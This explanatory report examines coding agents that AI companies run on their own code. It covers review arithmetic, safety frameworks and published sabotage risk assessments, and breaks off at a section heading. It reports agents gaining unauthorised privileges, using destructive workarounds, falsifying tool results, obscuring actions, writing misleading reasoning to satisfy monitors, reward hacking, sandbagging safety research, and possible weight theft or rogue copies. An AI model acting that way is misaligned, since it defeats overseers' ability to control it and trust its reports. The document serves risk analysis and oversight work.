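# Coding agents inside AI companies: sabotage and weight-theft risk below research-automation thresholds

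## AI agents inside AI companies, and the thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use their strongest models to work on their own software, often weeks or months before anyone outside the company can use those models. A model used this way is a coding agent, which writes, runs and changes software over many steps with tools and credentials the company gives it. The same companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which risks they test their models for and how they respond to those risks. Critics say these policies have not kept up with how the companies use their models internally.

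The strongest form of the criticism is that most frameworks impose special duties on internal use too late. The duties begin only once a model reaches a research-automation threshold, the level at which it can replace AI researchers or sharply speed up AI progress, and when that happens depends on the company's own tests of its model. But agents already work across a company's code and infrastructure, which can include the programs that train the next model and the tests that show whether it is safe. An agent with a good command of ordinary software engineering could do damage there as soon as it gets its credentials, without being a brilliant researcher.

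METR, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, made an early version of the argument in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), though it was criticising a different trigger for testing, public release. It argued that a powerful model can do harm before release, because a thief can copy it, an employee can misuse it, or the model itself can sabotage research. Developers were testing models before launch on the assumption that the danger came from customers' use. METR wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

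Google DeepMind moved some way in that direction in September 2025. Until then, it had reviewed safety cases (detailed arguments that the company has reduced a risk to a manageable level) before external launches. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) extended the reviews to large internal deployments, but only for models that reach the framework's advanced levels in machine-learning research. The dispute is now about whether the internal reviews should be limited to those models.

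### One task, from instruction to merged change

Suppose an engineer wants to fix a bug in the program that feeds data to a training run and describes the problem to an agent in ordinary language. The agent searches the company's source code, opens the files that look relevant, writes an edit, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. It may repeat this loop many times with nobody watching each step. Once the tests pass, it submits the edit as a proposed change with a short description. Automated checks run on the proposal, and a human engineer reviews it. If the reviewer approves, the company merges the edit into the shared code that other engineers, other agents and later training runs rely on.

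*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes the controls that might surround such a task, based on public material from Anthropic and OpenAI and research on controlling AI systems. In its generic company, at least some agents run in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can touch. Commands on an approved list run automatically, and most others need a person's permission. The company logs what agents do, automated monitors flag suspicious activity, and people examine a minority of cases in depth. A person ordinarily reviews the code before it is merged. Carlucci and colleagues note that a real company may not have all of these controls.

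Merging an agent's code is routine, but it deserves attention because it extends what the agent can affect. Before the merge, the agent can act only through its own session, within the limits of its sandbox and credentials. Afterward, the new code runs wherever the company runs it, with the permissions of those systems, and keeps running after the session ends. Review is the main barrier to a harmful merge, but Carlucci and colleagues point out that reviewers judge one change at a time, so they may miss how a series of acceptable changes has loosened a company's security rules.

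Critics see three risks in this ordinary workflow. The first is sabotage, in which an AI system damages code, research, safety evidence or oversight against its operators' intent. The second is weakened monitoring, in which a company gradually becomes less able to notice and stop sabotage because agents produce more than people can check and reviewers grow used to approving it. The third is weight exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's systems. Anyone who has the copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

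Human insiders could commit the same sabotage and theft. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives insiders and misbehaving models equal weight, and adds a further harm, staff using an internal model to build weapons or mount cyberattacks. But the disagreement over research-automation thresholds is mostly about what the agent might do on its own initiative.

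### What a model can do and what it is likely to do

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is how likely it is to do it. Nearly all thresholds in safety frameworks are capability thresholds. There is a decent reason for this, since a model that cannot write a working exploit will not write one, whatever its inclinations. But a model that can competently rewrite a training pipeline can also sabotage it, so its safety depends on its propensity and on the controls around it.

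METR examined internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, assessing their means, motive and opportunity. Motive corresponds roughly to propensity, and opportunity to the weakness of the safeguards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they lacked the means to make one that could robustly withstand security and monitoring. This is a judgement about what could have happened, not a report of an actual incident. METR also let the companies redact their own information and drop out silently, and it left out some unflattering claims that it thought neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Still, it had access to the companies' most capable internal models, including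 their raw reasoning, which almost no other outsiders have had.

Propensity is hard to measure in advance. Carlucci and colleagues considered quantifying the risk of losing control but decided against it, in part because they found propensity tests too immature to supply reliable inputs. OpenAI faced this problem in 2026 with an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods, the same model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff saw unwanted behaviour in limited internal use that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had seen, and then restored limited access. The episode is evidence for the value of monitoring models in use, but it also means that the company learned about the model's propensities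 from an internal deployment that its earlier tests had given no reason to stop.

### Inside and outside the company

Internal deployment means a company's use of a model it built, whether or not it has also released the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use the term more narrowly, for systems available exclusively within the developing organisation. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out models that a company sells to the public and also trusts with its own sensitive work. They define the term by task instead, counting any model that does AI research, generates training data, runs evaluations or maintains core infrastructure for its developer. The broader usage is better for the purposes of the criticism, because a released model with permission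 to edit the training code can damage it just as an unreleased one can.

Internal and external deployment differ a good deal even when the underlying model is the same. External customers use a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, through an interface that meters and logs their use. Inside the company, as Kwon and Casper describe it, employees may work with versions that comply with any request, change a model's standing instructions, and let it read proprietary code, launch training runs or call on other AI systems. Outsiders can also learn about external use from user reports, independent research and press coverage, but they see evidence of internal use only if the company publishes it.

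A company can use a model internally for some time before the public hears of it. Delaney and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 was used internally for roughly six months. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced skills in finding and exploiting security flaws, internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. Rules that start at release would not have covered those six weeks. Companies now treat the stages separately, at least on paper. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, pairs research with sandboxes, internal deployment with alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment with protection against misuse at scale.

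### How a safety framework works

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They vary widely, but most share a core of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", which require the company to respond in a certain way if a model reaches a certain level of capability.

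A company first identifies plausible ways a model's abilities could lead to severe harm, most often through biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research, and sets a threshold at the level of ability that would make each one possible. Google DeepMind calls its threshold for severe harm a Critical Capability Level. In April 2026 it added a lower one, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. Evaluators then try to draw out everything the model can do, because weak testing makes a model look safer than it is. If the model reaches or comes near the threshold, the company applies safeguards, such as tighter security around the weights, restrictions on use, or monitoring. Someone in the company then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether work on the model goes ahead, goes ahead with limits, or stops.

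OpenAI began applying safeguards to its model Astra before it had confirmed that the model was at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level in some field needs safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical needs them even during development. For cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra might be at that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools and applied its strictest security rules to Astra's workloads, many of which stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments.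 After further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold.

Astra also doesn't fit the criticism well, because a cyber threshold triggered these internal rules, not a research-automation threshold. OpenAI's framework had allowed for this for at least a year. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) records that a High rating in cybersecurity already triggered a requirement for safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment, though the framework only suggested possible safeguards and didn't specify which to use. The criticism describes a common pattern, but OpenAI is an exception.

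The decision is the least well-defined step. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, criticises frameworks for asking developers to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level without establishing what would be acceptable. The post allows one real exception, the graded security levels for protecting model weights. Usually, no one independent checks the judgement either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks. Seven scored zero for the involvement of internal audit, and only Anthropic's described in detail anything close to a dedicated executive risk officer.

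The timing of a duty also matters. A gate is a condition that a company must meet before it may use a model, whereas a reporting duty allows the use and requires an account of it afterwards. Google DeepMind's safety case review for large internal deployments is a gate. California's law on frontier AI includes a reporting duty, which requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Anthropic's Risk Report, its periodic published assessment of the risks of its models, also covers models already in use. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier gate, which would require structured safety documentation for any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to continue. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

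Quarterly reports let outsiders compare companies and give companies some reason to maintain the safeguards they must explain. But a report cannot recover weights that somebody has already copied, and if an agent has corrupted the safety evidence, the report may rely on that evidence. For harms of this kind, the critics want conditions that a company must meet before it gives an agent access.

### What "below the threshold" means

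When a model is described as "below the research-automation threshold", that is its developer's own finding, and the model may still be very capable. Anthropic (2026) gives an example in the public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version in force that February, if a model had crossed the research threshold, the company would have had to set out the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explain what it had done about them. Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold, but acknowledged in the same entry that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, because it had earlier promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

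Other developers have had similar difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several announced during 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold. A finding applies only to the area the company tested. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement separately from cybersecurity, so a model could be below the self-improvement threshold and still be able to break into well-protected systems unaided. An engineer who gives such a model a routine bug to fix is giving credentials to an agent that the research-automation rules do not yet cover.

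## What internal agents can reach and how much the companies rely on them

One routine bug fix exposes a company to very little risk, but the risk grows with the number of such tasks and with what the agents' credentials let them access. Companies have published a few figures on both, and some of the clearest come from Google.

### How much of the code agents write

In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval. The share had been 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). These percentages don't show how much code AI wrote. If engineers kept writing as much by hand as before, AI's output tripled and engineers had twice as much code to approve. If the total stayed the same, AI's output grew by half and the amount to approve didn't change.

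Google probably uses AI for a larger share of its code than most firms that write software. EconoTimes also cites a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The comparison is loose because the survey figure is a self-estimate for an earlier year and counts AI-assisted code as well as AI-generated code.

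Google gave a fuller account of its own AI work in October in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers one of its newest models. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), an article by the technology outlet Decrypt, reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Both can be true because a person can direct a change without writing any of the code.

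The 88% also implies that people neither steered nor contributed to roughly one change in eight. An engineer may still have approved those changes, as Pichai's statement in April suggests. But approving a finished change is a weaker check than directing the work, because the reviewer must infer from the result what the agent was doing and why.

Google found that AI was automating some parts of its AI research, with humans still involved, but it found no significant acceleration in the overall process of producing better models. So a model can write most of a company's code without much of the speed-up that a research-automation threshold is meant to detect.

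Writing code is only one step in producing software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task records and calendar entries. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. AI research has further steps that faster coding doesn't remove, such as waiting for computing time and deciding which results to believe.

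### Agents that run experiments

Google DeepMind has also given agents some control over research. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of its Gemini models, described this on the company's podcast in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that agents control part of the lab's computing budget, decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model, manage the resources and carry out the work. Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, adds that they evaluate the results.

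Permission to run experiments differs from permission to propose code changes. A proposed change doesn't affect the shared code until somebody merges it, but an experiment uses computing power as soon as it starts, and its result can affect what the researchers try next. If the agent also evaluates the result, a person may see only the agent's conclusion. According to Faisal, the lab keeps the agents' reasoning visible to humans, so researchers can check it. The lab has not said how much of its computing power the agents control or which experiments they run. An agent that tunes a few settings in small trial runs has much less influence than one that helps choose the training data.

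Press accounts of what Kavukcuoglu thinks this amounts to seem to conflict. Schock reports him as saying that the lab is still some way from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors. Four days later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that he had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The most likely explanation is that the term has two meanings. The News International uses it for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model, which is already happening at Google DeepMind. A fully automatic version that needs little help from scientists would be much further off.

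In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on how far AI companies might automate their own research. CSET describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. Some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. The second view does little to ease concerns about sabotage, because even an ordinary tool with permission to start training runs can start the wrong ones.

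### Where Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview widely in research and development, model training, security, and the safeguards on deployed models, according to its Alignment Risk Update on the model, which the forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* quotes at length. Only some of these settings involved frequent human interaction. Anthropic also used the model extensively as an autonomous agent, including for work that consumed computing resources, but did not give it permission to manage access controls.

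Access controls determine which people and programs may use which systems. An agent that can change them can give itself or another agent permissions that nobody intended. Withholding that ability is a sensible limit and makes the agent's other permissions easier to reason about, but it doesn't prevent the agent from misusing the permissions it already has.

The limit also has to hold in practice. The same post includes an analysis by another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, which the post's author had asked to read the documents. According to that analysis, the Update describes Mythos Preview gaining privileges beyond those it had, using destructive workarounds and, rarely, obscuring what it had done. This is a second-hand summary by an AI model, and the post's author disagreed with parts of its argument, though not with this list. If the summary is right, lacking permission does not always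 prevent Mythos Preview from taking an action.

Training code shapes the next model, security systems protect the current model's weights, and safeguards limit what outside users can do with it. When one model works on all three, its harmful tendencies can affect each of them. Dividing the work among unrelated systems would give a company some protection against this, but it would have more systems to understand and monitor.

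Anthropic's risk categories treat access and reliance separately from research ability. One category covers AI systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic judged that this category applied to Mythos Preview and to some earlier models, and it rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It placed Mythos Preview in the category even though it concluded that the model did not cross its research-automation threshold, which it defined as compressing two years of progress into one. It held that conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model.

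### The gap between internal and public models

The models that companies use internally may also be much stronger than the ones outsiders can examine. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had made public. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

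There is good evidence that a gap exists. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. These mathematical results don't show how much better the models are at software engineering, or whether the companies let them work on company code.

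The claim about control is harder to assess because the sources are anonymous and Mills does not report how often the models escaped control or under what conditions. Companies design some internal tests to provoke bad behaviour, so a model that is hard to contain in a test may behave acceptably in ordinary work. It may also behave worse over thousands of long tasks than it did in a short test. The report is worth taking seriously because of the number and position of its sources, but it cannot be used to estimate how often an agent would misbehave while fixing bugs.

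OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility includes how it uses models itself. Anthropic's spokesperson also said that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

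Anthropic's reply bears on a proposal, which Mills found people debating at both companies, to stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal use. This would protect the public from customers who misuse a model, but it would not protect the company's own code and computers and might put them at greater risk. A company that has paid to train a model it cannot sell has a strong reason to recover that expense through internal work. If the model is also the company's best programmer, engineers will want to give it the hardest tasks, which tend to need the most access.

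### How exposure grows when the model stays the same

The amount of use matters separately from capability. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, and one in a million includes a serious unsanctioned action, such as disabling a safety check to get a program to run. The company should expect 3.65 such actions a year. If review catches 90% of them, about one will get past it every three years.

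Then the company expands its use of the same model to 100,000 sessions a day. With the same rate of misbehaviour and quality of review, 3.65 actions a year now get past review. The expansion has cancelled out the whole benefit of review, although the model is no more capable than before.

The expected number of serious unsanctioned actions that get past review each year is 365 × N × p × (1 − c), where N is the number of sessions a day, p is the chance that a session includes such an action, and c is the share of those actions that review catches. The table also gives the chance that at least one gets past review in a year, assuming that the actions occur independently.

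| Sessions a day | Share that review catches | Expected number a year past review | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | 3.65 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.365 | 31% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 3.65 | 97% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 0.365 | 31% |

To offset ten times as many sessions, the company has to either cut the share of bad actions that review misses from 10% to 1% or use a model that misbehaves a tenth as often. Either would be a big improvement, and a company could easily expand its use of agents before achieving it.

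The formula has no term for research ability. A stronger model might do more harm with each action, or it might be more reliable and misbehave less often. The formula doesn't determine which effect is larger.

Broader permissions raise the risk, just as more sessions do. Suppose that only 2% of sessions can change training code at the earlier example company, which has 10,000 sessions and review that catches 90%. If agents misbehave equally often in every kind of session, about 0.007 serious actions a year get past review in sessions with that access, or roughly one every 137 years. If the company extends the access to half of its sessions without running more sessions, the figure rises to about 0.18, or one every five and a half years.

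Testing is unlikely to establish the value of p in advance, so for very rare behaviour, internal deployment becomes part of the test. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a company would need about three million sessions with no serious action. At 10,000 sessions a day that takes 300 days, and the result holds only if the company would have noticed every such action. A company can learn faster by testing situations likely to provoke misbehaviour, but then it has to judge how common those situations are in real work.

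### The weak assumption

The calculation's weakest assumption is that behaviour and detection are independent, meaning that review catches the same share of bad actions regardless of how many sessions there are or what the agents are doing.

More sessions mean more work for reviewers. Chen and Stratton found that agents lengthen reviews, which could mean that reviewers will struggle to keep up. More reassuringly, reviewers may be looking harder because they have learned that agents' code needs more correction. Review times and comments measure effort, not how many faults people missed. The data from the 718 firms also mostly covers ordinary software work, where reviewers look for mistakes rather than sabotage. If the tenfold expansion reduced the share of actions that review catches from 90% to 70%, about 11 a year would get past it, 30 times as many as before.

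Detection may also be worst for deliberate disobedience, which matters most. A company might measure its 90% catch rate on accidental faults, which nobody has tried to hide. An agent that deliberately disobeys its instructions may also try to make the change look harmless. Some people who spoke to Mills said the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading reasoning to satisfy monitors. A catch rate measured on accidental faults would overstate how often a company catches deliberate actions by a model like that.

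The sessions are also not independent, because copies of a model share the same weights, and a situation that leads one copy to misbehave may do the same to many others. An average of 3.65 actions a year could mean three or four in most years, or none for nine years and then 36 in the tenth. In the second case, the company's record would look encouraging until the tenth year. Its reviewers might also miss all 36 for the same reason.

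If reviewers catch one serious action, engineers can reduce the risk of more by looking for others like it, withdrawing the permission that made it possible, or retraining the model. OpenAI did something similar when it paused its long-running model and built new tests from the behaviour that staff had seen. A company that learns quickly should do better than a formula with fixed rates predicts, provided it catches the first case and can recover from it.

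### What the published figures leave out

Outsiders lack the data to do this calculation. Google's percentages measure code rather than sessions, and a single change may be one line or several thousand. They also don't show how much of the code belongs to systems that train, test or secure AI models, where a harmful change would matter most. Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview lists the areas where the model worked, but not how many sessions ran in each or how many ran without a person watching.

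The most useful disclosure would give the number of agent sessions at each level of access and the share of them in which a person approved the important steps. It would also report how often the company found serious unsanctioned actions and how well its reviewers detected faults planted to test them. Without that last figure, a low incident count could mean that the agents behave well or that the company is missing incidents.

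Companies have fair reasons not to publish all of this. A detailed map of what agents can reach would help anyone trying to break in, and competitors could learn something about how the company does its research from the number of sessions. Those reasons are weaker for publishing broad ranges or changes over time, and weaker still for confidential disclosure to an auditor or regulator, who could check whether a company had given its agents more access without improving its ability to monitor how they use it.

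## Sabotage of code, research and safety evidence

Anthropic applied to Mythos Preview a risk category for AI systems that are heavily relied on, have extensive access, and have some capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July also requires that such systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

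Reliance matters because a corrupted result does little harm if researchers were already going to check it. Access determines what the agent can damage. Autonomy lets it carry out a multi-step plan without being corrected, and subterfuge lets the damage last. A company decides how much to rely on an agent and how much access to give it, so it can bring an existing model within this threat model just by assigning that model more important work.

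The harm is indirect. A corrupted experiment might lead the company to trust a later, more powerful model that it should not have trusted. In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, the company says it is most concerned about very large increases in the likelihood of such harm, for example a rise of 50% or more in the chance of a global catastrophe. A 50% rise would turn a 2% chance into 3%. Nobody could observe such a change directly, so the company has to look for the kinds of action that might cause it.

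### Successor models and safety evidence

Anthropic expects the risk to appear first inside major AI companies, where agents may be able to manipulate how the company trains and deploys successor models and the evidence it uses to judge their safety. An agent could corrupt a successor's training data so that the new model misbehaves in certain situations. It could also tamper with safety experiments, or do poor work on safety research while appearing to try. Doing both would be worse than either alone, because the compromised evidence might make the corrupted model look safe.

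Anthropic sorts these possibilities into six pathways. In four of them, a model sabotages the company's own work by often deliberately underperforming on safety research (sandbagging), damaging a few important experiments or systems, leaving security weaknesses in code for later models to use, or poisoning training data. In the other two, a model copies its weights out of the company or runs an unapproved copy of itself on the company's computers.

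According to the Responsible Scaling Policy, irreversible sabotage would "generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. Once the company knows about damage to training or research, it can usually repair it by removing bad code, repeating an experiment or retraining a model, although some damage is permanent however quickly somebody notices it. The damage becomes hard to undo when people unknowingly keep building on it. Corrupted safety evidence is especially bad because the company would normally use that evidence to find out that something was wrong.

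Anthropic also argues that catching even a small share of attempts would probably prevent major harm from targeted sabotage, because staff would then search for the rest. The argument is weaker for stolen weights or an unapproved copy of the model, where one success could do serious damage before anyone responded. It also assumes there would be several attempts.

Anthropic has a mathematical argument for that assumption. Suppose a model has n good opportunities for sabotage and independently takes each with probability p. The chance of exactly one attempt is np(1 − p)^(n−1), which is highest when p = 1/n and is about 37% there for large n. So even at that rate, the model would more likely than not attack either never or at least twice.

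The argument is correct but less reassuring than it looks, because it groups making no attempt with making two or more. At the ideal rate, there is a 37% chance of no attempt, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. If any attempt occurs, there is about a 58% chance that it is the only one, and that chance rises at lower rates. Anthropic's finding that models were bad at acting at a chosen low rate is more reassuring. Under realistic conditions, they tended not to act at all.

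### Deliberate sabotage, overreach and human direction

The same harmful change to a training program can have different causes. The model's goal may be the damage itself or something that follows from it. The model may be overzealous in finishing its task and remove a safeguard that is in the way, causing the damage as a side effect. Or a person may have instructed or trained the model to make the change. A company may struggle to identify the cause from the changed code alone, and the remedies differ. For example, tests for hidden goals do little about an employee who gives harmful instructions.

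The policy covers systems directed toward sabotage "either deliberately or inadvertently", but Anthropic's assessments differ on which mistakes count. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The April assessment of Mythos Preview excluded "honest mistakes" but included harmful side effects of actions that the model should have known were unacceptable. It isn't always obvious how to classify an action, since an agent that deletes the wrong files may have misread its instructions or ignored them.

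Both assessments mostly leave out harm directed by people, such as an employee ordering an agent to corrupt an experiment, so a verdict of "very low" provides little information about that risk. Anthropic does consider whether somebody has poisoned a model's training data. It thinks this is unlikely, but acknowledges that its defences would work less well in that case, because the poisoned data could give the model a detailed plan that it could not have worked out alone.

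### The evidence on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 (actions contrary to its developers' intentions) to be "very low but not negligible". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had reached nearly the same conclusion in a pilot report on the company's summer 2025 models.

The case for Opus 4.6 rested mainly on the claim that the model had no dangerous goal that it pursued consistently. It resembled Opus 4.5, which customers and staff had used widely without Anthropic seeing warning signs. Simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings and monitoring of early use revealed no such goal. Anthropic also thought the model too error-prone to have hidden one across so many tests.

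One test of that last point, SHADE-Arena, instructs a model to complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its assigned work. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that a model with similar skill and a real hidden goal would almost certainly get caught. That conclusion is reasonable if the goal requires many successful attempts, but weaker if it requires only one, and attempts can fail without being detected. Anthropic did not consider the test strong evidence, partly because it had no human results for comparison.

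The assessment found that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking permission, and in rare cases sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. In early internal use, it aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which give access to other systems. When a tool failed, it sometimes falsified the result. Anthropic thought the simple goal of finishing assigned tasks explained this pattern well, and it found no apparent attempt to deceive a monitor that could read the model's reasoning.

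METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), based on an unredacted copy of the report, found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

### Mythos Preview, better behaved and riskier

Two months later Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released on almost every dimension it could measure, yet rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic explained that the model was more capable, so staff gave it harder work, more access and less supervision.

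The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects to the climbing-guide analogy because climbers choose to follow a guide, whereas the public is more like passengers on a plane with AI as its engine. The objection is fair, since people outside the company had no say in how much access the model got, but it doesn't undermine Anthropic's explanation of why a better-behaved model can be riskier.

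Anthropic's own account confirms the behaviours that the forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* reported second-hand. Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions and ordinary norms to get past technical obstacles, even at the risk of damage. But all the severe incidents involved earlier versions, before Anthropic added training that penalised gaining unauthorised privileges and using destructive workarounds.

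Anthropic was already using those earlier versions extensively inside the company, and the most worrying behaviour came to light during that use rather than in its test suite. Anthropic said it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. OpenAI had much the same experience with its long-running model.

Training may have contributed to the overreach. Anthropic found some reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, and said it had reduced the effects but not eliminated them. A model that scores well by going around an obstacle could learn to do the same at work. Anthropic thought this might have played a part, but mainly blamed lessons from training that carried over to new situations in unintended ways.

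Its monitoring found dishonesty about these actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's responses (two in a million). At a hypothetical ten million responses a day, that could still mean up to 20 cases a day, not counting any the monitoring missed.

Anthropic graded its reasons for thinking each pathway unlikely as strong, moderate or weak. The table compares the grades for the two models.

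| Pathway | Model's lack of inclination, Opus 4.6 | Model's lack of inclination, Mythos Preview | Monitoring and review, Opus 4.6 | Monitoring and review, Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent poor work on safety research | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Targeted damage to safety research | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Security weaknesses left in code | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
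| Poisoned training data | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying weights out of the company | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Running an unapproved internal copy | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Weak |

Five of the twelve grades fell and none rose, so the change between the two verdicts looks larger than their wording suggests. The grades fell partly because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was bigger than those between earlier releases, so Anthropic could infer less about this model from good experience with older ones.

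Outside the table, Anthropic put more weight on staff still checking research done by its models. It thought sandbagging was unlikely to lead to fundamentally wrong conclusions, or to make experiments take more than four times as long, on projects that were somebody's main priority. Slowing safety research that much would still be serious, particularly if other work on more capable models continued at full speed.

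### How far to trust the Mythos Preview verdict

Anthropic concluded "with moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Redwood Research, which works on methods for controlling AI systems, has examined a claim crucial to this argument, that the assessment would probably have detected a model with consistent misaligned goals. If that claim is wrong, the lack of findings is very weak evidence for Anthropic's conclusion. Redwood adds that the assessments are not yet critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe even if the assessments miss something.

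There is decent evidence that Mythos Preview would have struggled to hide such goals. Like other recent models, it could not reliably keep a password secret through long conversations. It completed the side task unnoticed in about 3.8% of SHADE-Arena attempts with long written reasoning, a low rate, though earlier models almost never managed it. Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal signals associated with recognising a test, in case it was behaving well only because it knew it was being tested. This made the model somewhat more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions but had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

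Anthropic sometimes tests its audits by training a model to misbehave and checking whether the auditors find the problem. In the most recent exercise, the audit missed a model that damaged code only under conditions the audit did not reproduce. The company's monitoring did catch the harmful behaviour, and audits had succeeded in all the earlier exercises. But the failure shows that a model can behave well throughout an audit and still do damage in a plausible working environment.

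Anthropic also discovered that in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the program scoring the model mistakenly had access to its written reasoning. Scoring a model's reasoning can teach it to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting sabotage. Anthropic doesn't know how much this affected Mythos Preview. The same mistake affected Opus 4.6, although the February report had said that Anthropic didn't train models in ways that directly encouraged their reasoning to look a certain way. One reason for believing that Opus 4.6 wasn't hiding anything was therefore partly wrong, though this doesn't show that it was hiding something.

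In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, lists further process failures from the same assessment, including direct training on misaligned behaviour and a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures, but they are also a reason to treat the "low" estimate as one that further discoveries could change.

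### Whether sabotage requires hidden aims

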